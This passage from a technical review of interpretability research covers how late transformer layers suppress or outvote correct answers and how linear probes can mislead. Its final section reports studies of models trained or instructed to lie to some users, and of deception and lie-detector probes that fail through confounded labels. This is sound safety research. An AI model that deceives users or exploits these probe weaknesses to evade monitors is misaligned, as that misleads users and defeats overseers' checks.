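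This measure is too coarse to settle the question. It compares a layer's whole output with the whole stream, so a layer can cancel one feature while strengthening another and end up with a cosine of zero. Csordás and colleagues warn that superposition also makes the measure harder to interpret. Residual vectors for different tokens tend to point in similar directions, so a negative cosine may mean only that a layer is reducing what they have in common.

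A study of individual neurons found the removal in much later layers. A simple MLP neuron detects a direction $w_{\text{in}}$ and writes a direction $w_{\text{out}}$. If the two are nearly opposite, the neuron removes what it detects. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, call these depletion neurons. They compared the weights in 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters. Neurons in these models also have a second input direction, which acts as a gate. The median cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers. Neurons with a strongly negative cosine were relatively rare and mostly in the last few layers.

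The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Gerstner and Schütze count every neuron equally, however often it fires, and leave out attention, while Csordás and colleagues measure what the layers write. Neither study blocked a component suspected of erasing information to see whether particular content then survived.

One neuron in OLMo-7B may be removing interference. It reads and writes a direction associated with the word "again". Some of its strongest activations occur when the residual vector points away from "again" in texts that have nothing to do with the word, and the neuron then cancels that component. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that it is correcting a false reading caused by overlap with other features. If so, it resembles the error correction in theories of superposition. When "again" is a plausible continuation, the same neuron reinforces it.

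### Suppression neurons and residual sharpening

The idea that models remove content they have already used appears most directly in a hypothesis about their last layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that models process text in four overlapping stages. Models first combine tokens into words and names, then build features, then turn these into candidate predictions. In the last stage, residual sharpening, models eliminate "obsolete features that add noise to the prediction".

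The main evidence comes from counting neurons by their effect on the logits. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding shows how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit. Neurons that strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens are called prediction neurons, and those that strongly lower them are called suppression neurons. In 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the network and peaked at about 85% of its depth. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) extended the count to models that run some layers repeatedly. In most of these, both kinds of neuron were concentrated in the final layers, which run only once.

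These counts are evidence of suppression, not of erasure. A neuron can lower the score of "Paris" without reading an earlier component's output about Paris, and the concept may remain decodable in other directions. Lad and colleagues list three possible functions for suppression neurons, namely deleting old features, ruling out unsuitable tokens and adjusting the model's confidence. In some Pythia models, the logit lens showed predictions becoming less certain in the last layers, which fits adjusting confidence better than deleting features.

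They also deleted whole layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models typically kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy. Deleting a layer also removes any erasing it does, so if leftover content were very harmful, deleting a middle layer that clears it should reduce accuracy more than this. However, other layers may take over some of the deleted layer's work, as later components seemed to do in GELU-4L.

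### A suppressing head that develops during training

If models learn to counteract harmful content, researchers should be able to observe this during training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed three Pythia models through training, using sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to predict who receives it. The correct answer is Mary, the name that appears once.

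Early in training, the models for a time preferred the repeated name. At its worst point, the model with 160 million parameters ranked the right name above the repeated one in only 32% of cases, although its general ability to predict text was improving. A group of attention heads was copying the repeated name to the output. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with their averages on sentences without a repeated name, the models' preferences shifted toward the right name.

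Later, each model developed a head that lowers the repeated name's score. The table compares this head at the worst point with the same head at the end of training. The last two columns show the results after the researchers put the head's final weights into the early model and changed nothing else. The logit difference is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's.

| Model | Attention to the repeated name | Direct effect on its logit | Logit difference after transplanting the head | Share of the eventual improvement |
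|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.01 → 0.93 | −0.03 → −6.22 | −0.75 → +0.85 | 35% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.06 → 0.34 | −0.01 → −2.10 | −0.70 → +1.88 | 68% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.01 → 0.53 | −0.03 → −7.27 | −0.54 → +0.98 | 41% |

The transplant is strong evidence that what this head learned helps correct the error. Other components must contribute too, because the finished models still chose the right name in 78% to 99% of cases when the head's output was replaced, although their preference for it weakened.

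The order of events suggests that training produced the suppressing head because the copying heads were promoting a wrong answer. Dahiya and Blondin consider this possible but note that the training data could also explain the order. In either case, the head counteracts a wrong answer that competes for the output, rather than clearing away a result the model has finished using.

The finished models also use information about the name they suppress. In the smallest model, replacing the internal vectors at the name's second mention raised the logit difference by 0.95 at the worst point in training but lowered it by 4.12 at the end. By then, the model relied on information at that position to avoid writing the name.

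### How well interference explains the results

The interference explanation fits L0H2 best. The six heads read its output and cancel it along its original direction, which neither converting content to the output format nor specialising in the next token would require. A plausible reason for the cancellation is that L0H2's output points towards tokens such as "State" and "Church" regardless of the text, so leaving it in the stream could distort the final scores.

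But Janiak and colleagues don't report whether the model's predictions got worse when L0H2's output stayed in place. Even if the predictions did get worse, the reason would be unclear, because the patch also stops the layer 2 heads from using that output for anything else. A cleaner test would let these heads work normally, add L0H2's output back after layer 2 and measure the loss.

The sorting transformers described earlier, which leave used content in place, show why this measurement matters. When researchers removed the first attention layer's output after the first MLP had read it, at least 98.5% of predictions stayed the same in all 17 models tested. Removing the first MLP's output just before the unembedding had little effect in 12 of the models, but in the other five only 2% to 47% of predictions stayed the same. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*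 reports how often predictions stayed the same, and the models already sorted almost perfectly, so the tests could hardly have revealed any benefit from these removals, although the loss might have.

There is some indirect evidence that space in the residual stream is scarce. In *Residual Matrix Transformers*, Mak and Flanigan (2025) replaced the residual vector with an associative memory, which lets the stream grow without enlarging the rest of the model. Their model matched an ordinary transformer's loss with 58% less computation and 25% fewer parameters, and enlarging the stream improved the model further. A shortage of space would explain these results, but the new design also keeps the size of signals more stable from layer to layer, which could account for part of the gain.

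The other findings fit rival explanations at least as well. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B at earlier positions barely affected later tokens, as one would expect if those layers specialise in predicting the next token. Suppression neurons may serve to adjust confidence or shift predictions towards common words, but none of these studies tested whether suppression is stronger for rare words. Dilution can occur without any component targeting old content, and it is much better documented in large models than erasure.

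## Experiments on correct answers that lose at the output

A model can compute a correct answer and, without erasing it, still output a wrong one if the wrong token ends up with a higher logit. Late components can cause this by lowering the correct token's logit or by raising a wrong token's, and both count as suppression.

### False examples and the heads that copy them

The earliest detailed evidence concerns models released between 2019 and 2023. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, followed by a new case to classify. The labels in a prompt were either all right or all wrong in a consistent way, with each class given another class's label. Across 14 datasets, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate after wrong examples than after right ones.

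Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples in the prompt were right or wrong. From what they call the critical layer onward, accuracy rose with right examples and fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, this split happened between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets. On all but one dataset, reading the answer after layer 16 was more accurate than running the whole model, an effect they call overthinking.

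To find which components were responsible, they set the outputs of the late attention heads, the late MLPs or both to zero. The table gives average accuracy after wrong examples, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Full model | No late heads | No late MLPs | No late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.7% |
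| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 46.1% |

In GPT-J, removing only the late heads helps as much as removing the late layers, and removing those layers lowers accuracy by only 1.5 points when the examples are right. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, is an exception. Wrong examples lower its accuracy by about 16 points too, but removing its late heads doesn't help, so something else must cause most of that loss.

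Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect in GPT-J to individual heads. They looked for heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new case. Removing the five that did this most, about 1% of all heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the gap between right and wrong examples, while removing five random heads barely helped. On a toy task, these five heads raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the right label's, which is the main reason the right answer loses here. Halawi and colleagues call them false induction heads, after the induction heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying.

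The model may not be making an error, since a prompt that consistently swaps the labels arguably defines a new task. But the middle layers seem to reflect the labels' ordinary meaning. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one dataset, reading an earlier layer no longer gave better than random accuracy. A more serious gap is that they used only the logit lens and didn't test whether a probe could still find the right label at the last layer.

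### Stopping at an earlier layer

Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, also found overthinking in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and based a safeguard on this finding. Always stopping at the same layer would lose some of the benefit of good examples, so their system chooses where to stop for each input. It reads an answer from successive layers and stops when the model's confidence passes a threshold $\lambda$. If the confidence never passes $\lambda$, the system discards the examples and asks the model the question without them.

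The researchers choose $\lambda$ on calibration data by measuring how much the context $c$ hurts:

$$\ell_c = \ell\big(\bar{y}_\lambda(x,c),\,y\big) - \ell\big(\hat{y}(x),\,y\big)$$

The first term is the system's loss on question $x$ with the context, and the second is the full model's loss without the context. The method keeps the average of this difference below a chosen limit for new inputs that resemble the calibration data, but it doesn't guarantee that the difference stays below the limit for any particular prompt.

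The system never stops in the first half of the network, because layers there often assign high confidence to wrong answers. A high-confidence reading from an intermediate layer is therefore weak evidence that late layers have suppressed a right answer. In a test with misleading passages, the system fell back to answering without the passages for 3.0% of questions, compared with 0.9% when the passages were helpful. When it fell back with misleading passages, the fallback answer beat the early answer 71% of the time.

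### Counting letters

Models also miscount letters, even when the prompt contains no false examples to suggest a wrong answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from 2024 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right count was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models answered 1 almost every time, while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly.

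A linear probe nevertheless recovered the count at the word's last token with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words it had not seen in training, and whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. At the prompt's last token, where the model has to predict the count, the probe's accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80%. So part of the problem arises before any late suppression, because the count isn't always readable at the position where the model has to predict it.

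To look for suppression, the researchers took about 100 wrong answers and followed the gap between two probabilities through the layers with the logit lens:

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{chosen count}) - P(\text{correct count})$$

In Llama-3.2-3B, the final MLP widened this gap by about 7.5 percentage points, and the final attention heads widened it by only 0.2. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final MLP added 8 points, the final attention heads added 9, and the MLP one layer earlier added 4. Of these components, only the final MLP had a sizeable effect in both models.

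The probability gap between the wrong and right answers can exaggerate suppression. Suppose a middle layer gives the wrong count a probability of 2% and the right count 1%, and the last layer gives them 60% and 30%. The gap grows from 1 point to 30, although in both layers the wrong count is twice as likely as the right one and their logits differ by $\ln 2$. Late layers convert the prediction into the output format, so probability gaps tend to widen there even without suppression. And if the sample contains only wrong answers, the gap has to be positive at the last layer.

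Datta and colleagues avoided this problem in their activation patching experiments by scoring them with logits. They copied activations from a prompt the model got right into an altered prompt and measured the logit lead of the first prompt's answer. Copying the activations of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B reduced that lead by 10% to 15% of the difference in lead between the two prompts. This is better evidence that a component suppresses the correct answer, though the effect is modest. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and instruction-tuned versions showed the same pattern in late layers.

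### Readable answers to factual questions

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) used factual questions to study how the correct token loses to other tokens. They gave 500 short questions from the PopQA dataset to eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and later repeated the experiment on five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion. They counted a question as a failure if the first token of the correct answer didn't score highest among tokens that contain a letter or digit. Each of the first eight models failed on 358 to 426 questions.

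The researchers read the layers between 40% and 90% of the network's depth in three ways: with the logit lens, with a translator like the tuned lens, and with a probe trained to pick out correct answers. They call a failure readable if the right token's best score in these layers is higher than every decoy's. The decoys are up to eight answers to other questions of the same type, such as other birthplaces.

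| Reader | Readable share of failures, across eight models |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23% to 42% |
| Translator | 33% to 43% |
| Trained probe | 27% to 31% |
| The same probe trained on random labels | 10% to 15% |
| Logit lens, translator and trained probe all agree | 10% to 16% |

With eight decoys, a random ordering puts the right answer first one time in nine (11%), and the randomised control does about as well. The other three readers clearly do better. They often disagree about which failures are readable, but less than they would if they were independent. In Llama-3.1-8B, 13.4% of failures are readable by all three, compared with the 4.6% expected from independent readers with the same individual rates.

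The readable share is not a count of the facts a model knows. The right token may outrank all eight decoys and still rank far down the full vocabulary. If right answers tend to be more common than decoys, a probe could also beat the control just by favouring common answers, because the control is trained on random labels and never learns that shortcut.

### The selection margin

Whether the right token $a$ wins depends on its lead over its strongest rival $b$, which Ruscio and Thompson call the selection margin:

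$$M = z_a - z_b$$

To see where a negative margin comes from, they split the normalised final vector $h$ into its average over all questions, $\bar{h}$, and the remainder, $\Delta h$. If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the unembedding's columns for the two tokens, the margin is

$$M = \underbrace{\bar{h}\cdot(w_a - w_b)}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{\Delta h\cdot(w_a - w_b)}_{\text{context}}$$

The baseline shows which token the model would favour given only the kind of question it was answering. The rival had a higher baseline than the correct answer in 67% to 82% of failures, and its average baseline advantage across all failures was 1.1 to 2.0 logits. Tokens with a high baseline also tend to be common, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.57 between baseline and log frequency.

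This gives limited support to the idea that late layers shift uncertain predictions towards frequent tokens, because some of the imbalance comes from how the researchers pick the rival. The rival is by definition the token that did best against the right answer, and tokens with a high baseline do well more often. Frequency favours rivals, but it seldom decides the outcome alone. Removing the direction associated with frequency from the final vector corrected only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for a random change of the same size.

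A much more effective edit raises the right answer directly. Let $u_a$ be the unit vector in the direction of $w_a$. The answer's support is $\pi = h \cdot u_a$, and $T$ is the median support among questions the model answered correctly. The edit sets the support to that level:

$$h' = h + (T - \pi)\,u_a$$

Editing the correct answer's support put the right token first in 83% to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. Setting the rival's support to its typical level instead worked in only 3% to 8%. In the Qwen3 models, the answer edit's success rate ranged from 47% for the smallest to 85% for the largest.

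The researchers supply the answer when they choose $u_a$, so these high rates don't show that the model had it. The edit works even better on unreadable failures. When Ruscio and Thompson paired readable failures with unreadable ones that had similar margins, the readable ones recovered 7 to 16 points less often in all eight models, a clear difference in five.

Simple arithmetic could explain this. Suppose the edit raises the right token's score to 10, and in two failures that token trails its rival by 3. The edit makes the right token win if the original scores were 5 and 8, but not if they were 8 and 11. Readable failures may more often be of the second kind, with strong support for both tokens. The Qwen3 results fit this explanation, since readable failures there had more support for the right answer at about the same margin. Ruscio and Thompson don't claim to have shown the cause.

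The exact condition takes into account that the edit also moves the rival's score. The rival stays ahead whenever

$$z_b + (T-\pi)\,(u_a \cdot w_b) - T\,\lVert w_a\rVert > 0$$

This held for 7% to 16% of failures in the eight models, and the edit corrected none of them. That match follows from the algebra, so it confirms the calculation but does not explain why the models erred.

The recording problem that Kazei describes led an earlier version of the work to report that the edit almost never worked in Qwen2.5-3B. The code normalised the final vector a second time, and the result matched the model's own top token in only 16% of test cases, compared with 98% after the correction. With the corrected code and revised prompts, the edit worked in 91% of failures.

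### One fact in two phrasings

An edit would be more informative if it didn't supply the answer by hand. Ruscio and Thompson came closer to this with questions that a model answered correctly in one format, such as "Question: ... Answer:", and incorrectly in another, such as "Q: ... A:". They found 18 to 45 such pairs of prompts per model.

Researchers took the residual vector at the last position from the successful run, just before the last quarter of the layers, and put it into the failing run. The right token then ranked first in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the vector came from a successful run on a different question. Much of the difference between success and failure is therefore already present before the last quarter. Late suppression can't be the whole explanation for these failures, because the same late layers produce the right token when they receive the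 vector from the successful run.

Copying only the late MLPs' outputs from the successful run worked in 50% to 90% of cases, compared with at most 10% when the outputs came from a run on a different question. Copying only the late attention outputs worked in 24% to 64% of cases and clearly beat its control in only two models. MLPs in the middle and late layers can evidently add support for a right answer, although in letter counting the final MLP lowers it.

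In another test, the researchers took failing runs in which the right answer was still readable and removed that answer's direction at the layer where the logit lens showed it most strongly. The final margin fell by a further 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. These eight-model results are provisional because the code matched records by question text, but the Qwen3 runs, which used proper identifiers, gave a similar drop of 1.6 to 3.8 logits.

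This result counts against erasure. If a later component normally cancelled the trace, removing it earlier would leave that component with nothing to cancel, and the final score would hardly change. A large drop means the trace was still adding to the right answer's score, but not enough to make it the highest.

### Why the first token is not enough

When Ruscio and Thompson applied the edit during text generation, the model produced the right first token in 83% to 93% of failures, but the full correct answer in only 31% to 38%.

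The main reason is probably that the edit changes the final vector after every layer has run. Attention heads at later positions read from the layers below, so they never receive the edited vector. The edit affects later positions only through the token it produces, while the middle layers at the edited position still hold whatever led the model towards the wrong answer. For example, if the right answer is "San Diego" and the edit forces "San", the model may continue with "Francisco".

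Even the successful third is hard to interpret, because the edit supplies all of a one-token answer and a strong hint to a longer one. Someone who has never learned a fact can sometimes complete it from its first word. The edit does raise accuracy. Qwen3 models got 21% to 37% of the answers right with it, compared with 1.5% to 5.0% of the same answers when they only had to start with a letter or digit.

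### Right values in the final layer

Ruscio and Thompson's readers stopped at 90% of the network's depth, so they don't show whether a linear probe could find the losing answer at the end of the network. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* with a simple memory task. A prompt sets KEY1 to one word and KEY2 to another, such as "apple" and "banana", with filler text after each, and then asks for KEY1. In a harder version, a single key receives several values in turn and the model has to give the first.

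The researchers excluded errors where Qwen2.5-3B wrote something other than one of the roughly 50 candidate words, and trained probes on the trials where it chose a wrong candidate. A random guess among the candidates would be right about 2% of the time.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy on all trials | Middle-layer probe on errors | Final-layer probe on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% |
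| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 39.0% |
| One key, first value | 256 | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% |
| One key, first value | 512 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |

The 73.9% comes from the easiest of the four settings. In all four, however, the value is far easier to read from the final layer than from the middle one, so the signal does not fade towards the output. This is probably because the value stays at its original position in the prompt until late attention heads bring it to the end. When Karim and colleagues patched activations from successful runs into failing ones, late attention tended to restore the right value and late MLPs tended to corrupt it, which suggests that the right value reaches the end of the prompt and loses to a wrong one within the same few layers.

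The probe may be finding the main alternative to the word the model chose, rather than the value of KEY1. It was given only cases the model got wrong, and the two-key prompts contain one main alternative, so this simpler method could work well. That would still show that the correct word is readable in the final layer, but not that the model has linked it to KEY1.

Karim and colleagues express the gap as a ratio. If $V$ is the correct value, $H$ the final vector and $Y$ the candidate with the highest score, it is

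$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}$$

The numerator is called "used" information, though it measures only what the chosen word reveals. The ratio is less informative than the probe because, under the injectivity theorem, the denominator is always at its maximum, no matter how hard the value is to read.

With 1,024 filler tokens, repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers on the two-key task from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that distance causes the failure, but not that the original value was available at the end, because the repetition adds fresh copies.

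### How the gap develops during training

Correct answers that lose at the output become easier to find as training progresses. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment with names and tasks, the probe's success on Pythia-1.4B's errors rose from 75 of 330 after 1,000 training steps to the 225 of 272 mentioned earlier. In a separate set of trials, the correct answer also got closer to winning. It ranked second in 12 of 232 early errors and 43 of 193 late ones, and the winning answer's median lead shrank from 2.9 logits to 1.6.

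The researchers also tried to repair the errors by adding, at an intermediate layer, a vector that points from the model's answer to another one. The table shows how many errors this corrected.

| Training step | Pushed towards the correct task | Pushed towards the probe's choice | Pushed in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 of 324 | 3 of 324 | 5 of 324 |
| 8,000 | 239 of 298 | 56 of 298 | 12 of 298 |
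| 143,000 | 241 of 271 | 174 of 271 | 21 of 271 |

The push towards the probe's choice is more informative because it doesn't use the correct answer for the trial. At the end of training, it raised accuracy over all 400 trials from 32% to 75%. Unlike Ruscio and Thompson's edit, this shows that the model's own intermediate state contains enough readable information to correct most of its errors. The improvement over training is harder to explain. By step 8,000 the model already responded well to a push towards the correct task, so better choices by the probe may account for much of the later gain, but the saved data aren't enough to confirm this.

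Later training can change a model's output without a matching change in probe accuracy. During 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's accuracy on the task fell from 59% to 51%, while the probe's accuracy showed no clear trend.

When an answer loses narrowly, a monitor that reads all the model's output scores (logits) may do as well as one that probes its layers. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested six models on following a variable's value through a Python program. When a model gave a wrong value, the value the probe recovered was the model's second choice in 29% to 41% of cases, and the probe never outperformed the logits.

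### Erased, outvoted or never used

An outvoted answer contributes to the final scores and loses. Information can also be readable without contributing anything.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) describe a possible example in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and inserted a wrong result for an earlier step. Linear probes detected the corrupted prompts with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model tested, but the same probes predicted which corrupted prompts would lead to a wrong final answer with an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.53. The ordinary instruction-tuned models never expressed doubt in their answers.

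This doesn't establish that the models ignore the signal. Goel and colleagues trained the probe to separate corrupted prompts from clean ones, so its score has no particular reason to vary with success among corrupted prompts. They claim only that the corruption is decodable, and they didn't remove the signal to see whether the answers changed. Nesting depth in the bracket-matching transformers described earlier is better evidence of an ignored signal, although one intervention showed that those models make some use of it.

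| Outcome | What happens to the information | What would show it | Best example so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | A later component reads it and writes its negative | It survives when that component can no longer read it | One attention head's output in GELU-4L |
| Outvoted | It raises the right answer's score, but a rival scores higher | A probe finds it at the last layer, and removing it lowers the right answer's score further | Readable failures on factual questions |
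| Never used | It is readable, but the output doesn't depend on it | Removing every readable copy changes nothing | Nesting depth in small bracket-matching models |

No single experiment meets both conditions for an outvoted answer. Ruscio and Thompson removed the trace but didn't probe the last layer. Karim and colleagues did probe it, but they didn't remove what the probe found. The false induction heads also fit the pattern of an outvoted answer, since they mainly raise the score of a competing answer. Letter counting is a mixed case, because some of the information is already harder to read at the final position before the last layers add to the problem.

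The outcomes call for different monitors. A monitor may find an outvoted answer in the last layer or even among the highest logits, but it has to read an erased result before the component that cancels it. If the model never used the information, an alarm based on it may be accurate about the input but not help predict what the model will do. The same distinctions apply to models trained to give false answers, except that the wrong answer wins there because training rewarded it.

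## What a mid-layer probe score can and cannot show

Suppose a probe for deception fires on a middle layer while a model answers a question. To conclude that the model is deceiving the user, we have to assume that the probe detects deception itself and not something correlated with it in the probe's training examples. We also have to assume that the model worked the information out instead of carrying it over from the prompt, that the information affects what the model does, and that the model hasn't considered the idea and rejected it. Controlled experiments show that any of these assumptions can fail.

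### One probe, two labels

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) describes a game in which a model should lie to some users and not to others. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. To play well, the model has to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each trial also sets a random code for the answer, such as K for 1 and L for 0, so that no letter always stands for the same value. With that code and a secret bit of 1, the labels are:

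| | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the game requires | 1 | 0 |
| Letter the model should write | K | L |

On ally trials, the secret bit always equals the required answer, so a probe trained for the secret bit on these trials alone has the same training data as a probe trained for the required answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Neither the training data nor tests on new ally trials can show which of the two the probe has learned.

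On rival trials, the secret bit and the required answer are opposites. Switching from one label to the other turns every positive case into a negative one, so for any fixed probe

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

A truth score near zero therefore means that the probe detects the required answer almost perfectly. It doesn't mean that the truth has disappeared.

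Jayabahu studied Gemma-2-9B after reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for lying to rivals. The model lied on every rival trial in the test. A probe fitted only on ally trials scored perfectly in earlier layers, but its score began to fall around the middle of the network and reached 0.006 at the last layer, averaged over three training runs. A second probe, fitted on both ally and rival trials, scored 1.000 on the same last-layer activations in all three runs. It reached that score by layer 4 and kept it through the last layer. A researcher with only the first probe could easily have concluded that the model erases or hides the truth in its later layers.

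The bit is 1 when an ally should hear 1 or a rival should hear 0, and 0 in the other two cases. No threshold on a weighted sum of the required answer and the user's role can separate the 1s from the 0s, so the second probe must be using something else in the last layer that encodes the bit linearly.

An ally-only probe doesn't always reverse. Two other trained models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. A reversal is possible because the labels are ambiguous, but the model's training and behaviour seem to affect whether one occurs.

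Jayabahu points out that the mixed probe had 700 training examples and the ally-only probe had about 350, so part of the improvement may come from the extra data. But more ally trials alone could not have distinguished the two labels, because the labels agree on every ally trial. Fitting a mixed probe also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which nobody has for a model that hasn't yet been caught lying.

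A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy of it. In another version of the game, the model has to infer the bit. The prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests that it was reading a result the model had computed. But none of the models lied reliably in this version, so the experiments don't show whether a truth that a model has inferred stays readable while the model consistently lies about it.

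### Ambiguous labels in other probes

The same problem affects probes proposed for real use. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. The two usually agree, so a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers may have learned either. Where the two strongly disagreed, the probes often ranked wrong answers that the model judged correct above right answers that it judged wrong.

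Many deception probes learn from pairs of instructions, a method that *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes. Researchers place the same factual statement after a system prompt that asks for honesty and after one that asks for dishonesty, then train the probe to tell which prompt preceded it. The label therefore records what the prompt asked for, not whether the model lied. Researchers also leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't simply judge whether the statement is true.

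Jayabahu calculates how often the two coincide. If both instructions are equally common, and the model lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the dishonest one, the label matches actual lying in a share

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_h) + d_d\right]$$

of cases. For a model that lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to be dishonest, that is 77.5%. In a further test, Jayabahu inserted responses that didn't state the bit at all, so they contained neither a truth nor a lie. Probes could still tell which instruction the model had received.

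von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, removed the clue that the prompt provides. They asked models to play characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, and collected true answers from the same models in their ordinary role. They then put both kinds of answer after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer predicted which was true. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from an AUROC of 0.901 to 0.328, while some other probes hardly changed.

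One of the probes that held up, trained on nearly 130,000 responses, was mostly tracking whether an answer followed the formatting instruction rather than whether it was correct. The researchers tested it on items such as a request for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, comparing the wrong answer "[11]" with the right answer "(13)". The probe scored 0.032 on these items.

Von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the instructions called for false answers, and a new probe then scored 0.976 on the characters and 1.000 on the bracket test. They designed those examples with these clues in mind, so the high scores are little evidence of how the probe would handle clues nobody has thought of yet. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for known clues but scored only 0.171 on the characters.

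### Refitting the probe for each condition

Researchers often fit a new probe for every prompt or training checkpoint and compare the scores. Any difference may then come from the model or from the probe. To separate the two sources, Jayabahu kept the weights of Llama-3.1-8B fixed and varied only the wording of the system prompt that told the model how to treat rivals.

A single probe, fitted on one wording and then frozen, had last-layer truth scores between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials for 14 other wordings. New probes fitted only on ally trials for those 14 wordings scored from 0.080 to 1.000, and the low scores could make it look as if some wordings made the model hide the truth. For one wording, the new probe and the frozen probe were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

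Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread. Two of the wordings each led to lies on about 80% of rival trials, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Across 12 pairs of wordings with similar rates of lying, the refitted scores typically differed by 0.335. The frozen scores, available for 10 of those pairs, typically differed by 0.025.

A frozen probe can also mislead, by scoring low on information that is still readable along a different direction. When Jayabahu applied probes fitted on the stated bit to the inferred bit in a Gemma model, they scored as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the inferred bit reached 1.000 by layer 24. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores, since a frozen probe tests only whether the original direction still works and a refitted probe tests whether any direction does.

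Many of the layer-by-layer curves described earlier come from probes fitted separately at each layer. If two labels coincide in the training data, probes in the middle of the network may track one label while probes near the end track the other. The resulting drop in score would look like a loss of information.

### What the input already gives away

A probe can also succeed because the answer is already in the prompt, so the useful comparison is with a simple reader of the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this reader's score the floor. If the best possible score is the ceiling, the share of the remaining range that the probe covers is

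$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg applied this to well-known studies from 2022 to 2024. One trained probes on Llama-2-Chat to predict a user's age, gender, education and social status. A classifier that counts short strings of text in the conversation did about as well. The conversations were role-played, and the supposed user was meant to reveal these attributes, so the probes' high scores can't show whether the model forms its own representation of the user.

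Truth probes did much better. When Garg trained a text classifier on comparisons of numbers and tested it on Spanish translations, it got 49% right, no better than guessing. The published probes got 97%, which gives

$$U = \frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.94$$

The wording of the statements can't explain that result. But the text classifier was 97% to 99% accurate on the number comparisons, so a probe both trained and tested on those would have shown almost nothing.

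The choice of labels can reverse the conclusion drawn from a probe score. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. Predicting the board from who placed each disc, while ignoring the flips, gets 80% of the squares right. A linear probe for "black", "white" or "empty" gets only 74%. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player to move, a linear probe gets 99%, which is 92% of the way from the floor to a perfect score.

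Other controls replace the text reader with a smaller model or with the model's own output probabilities. The table compares several of them.

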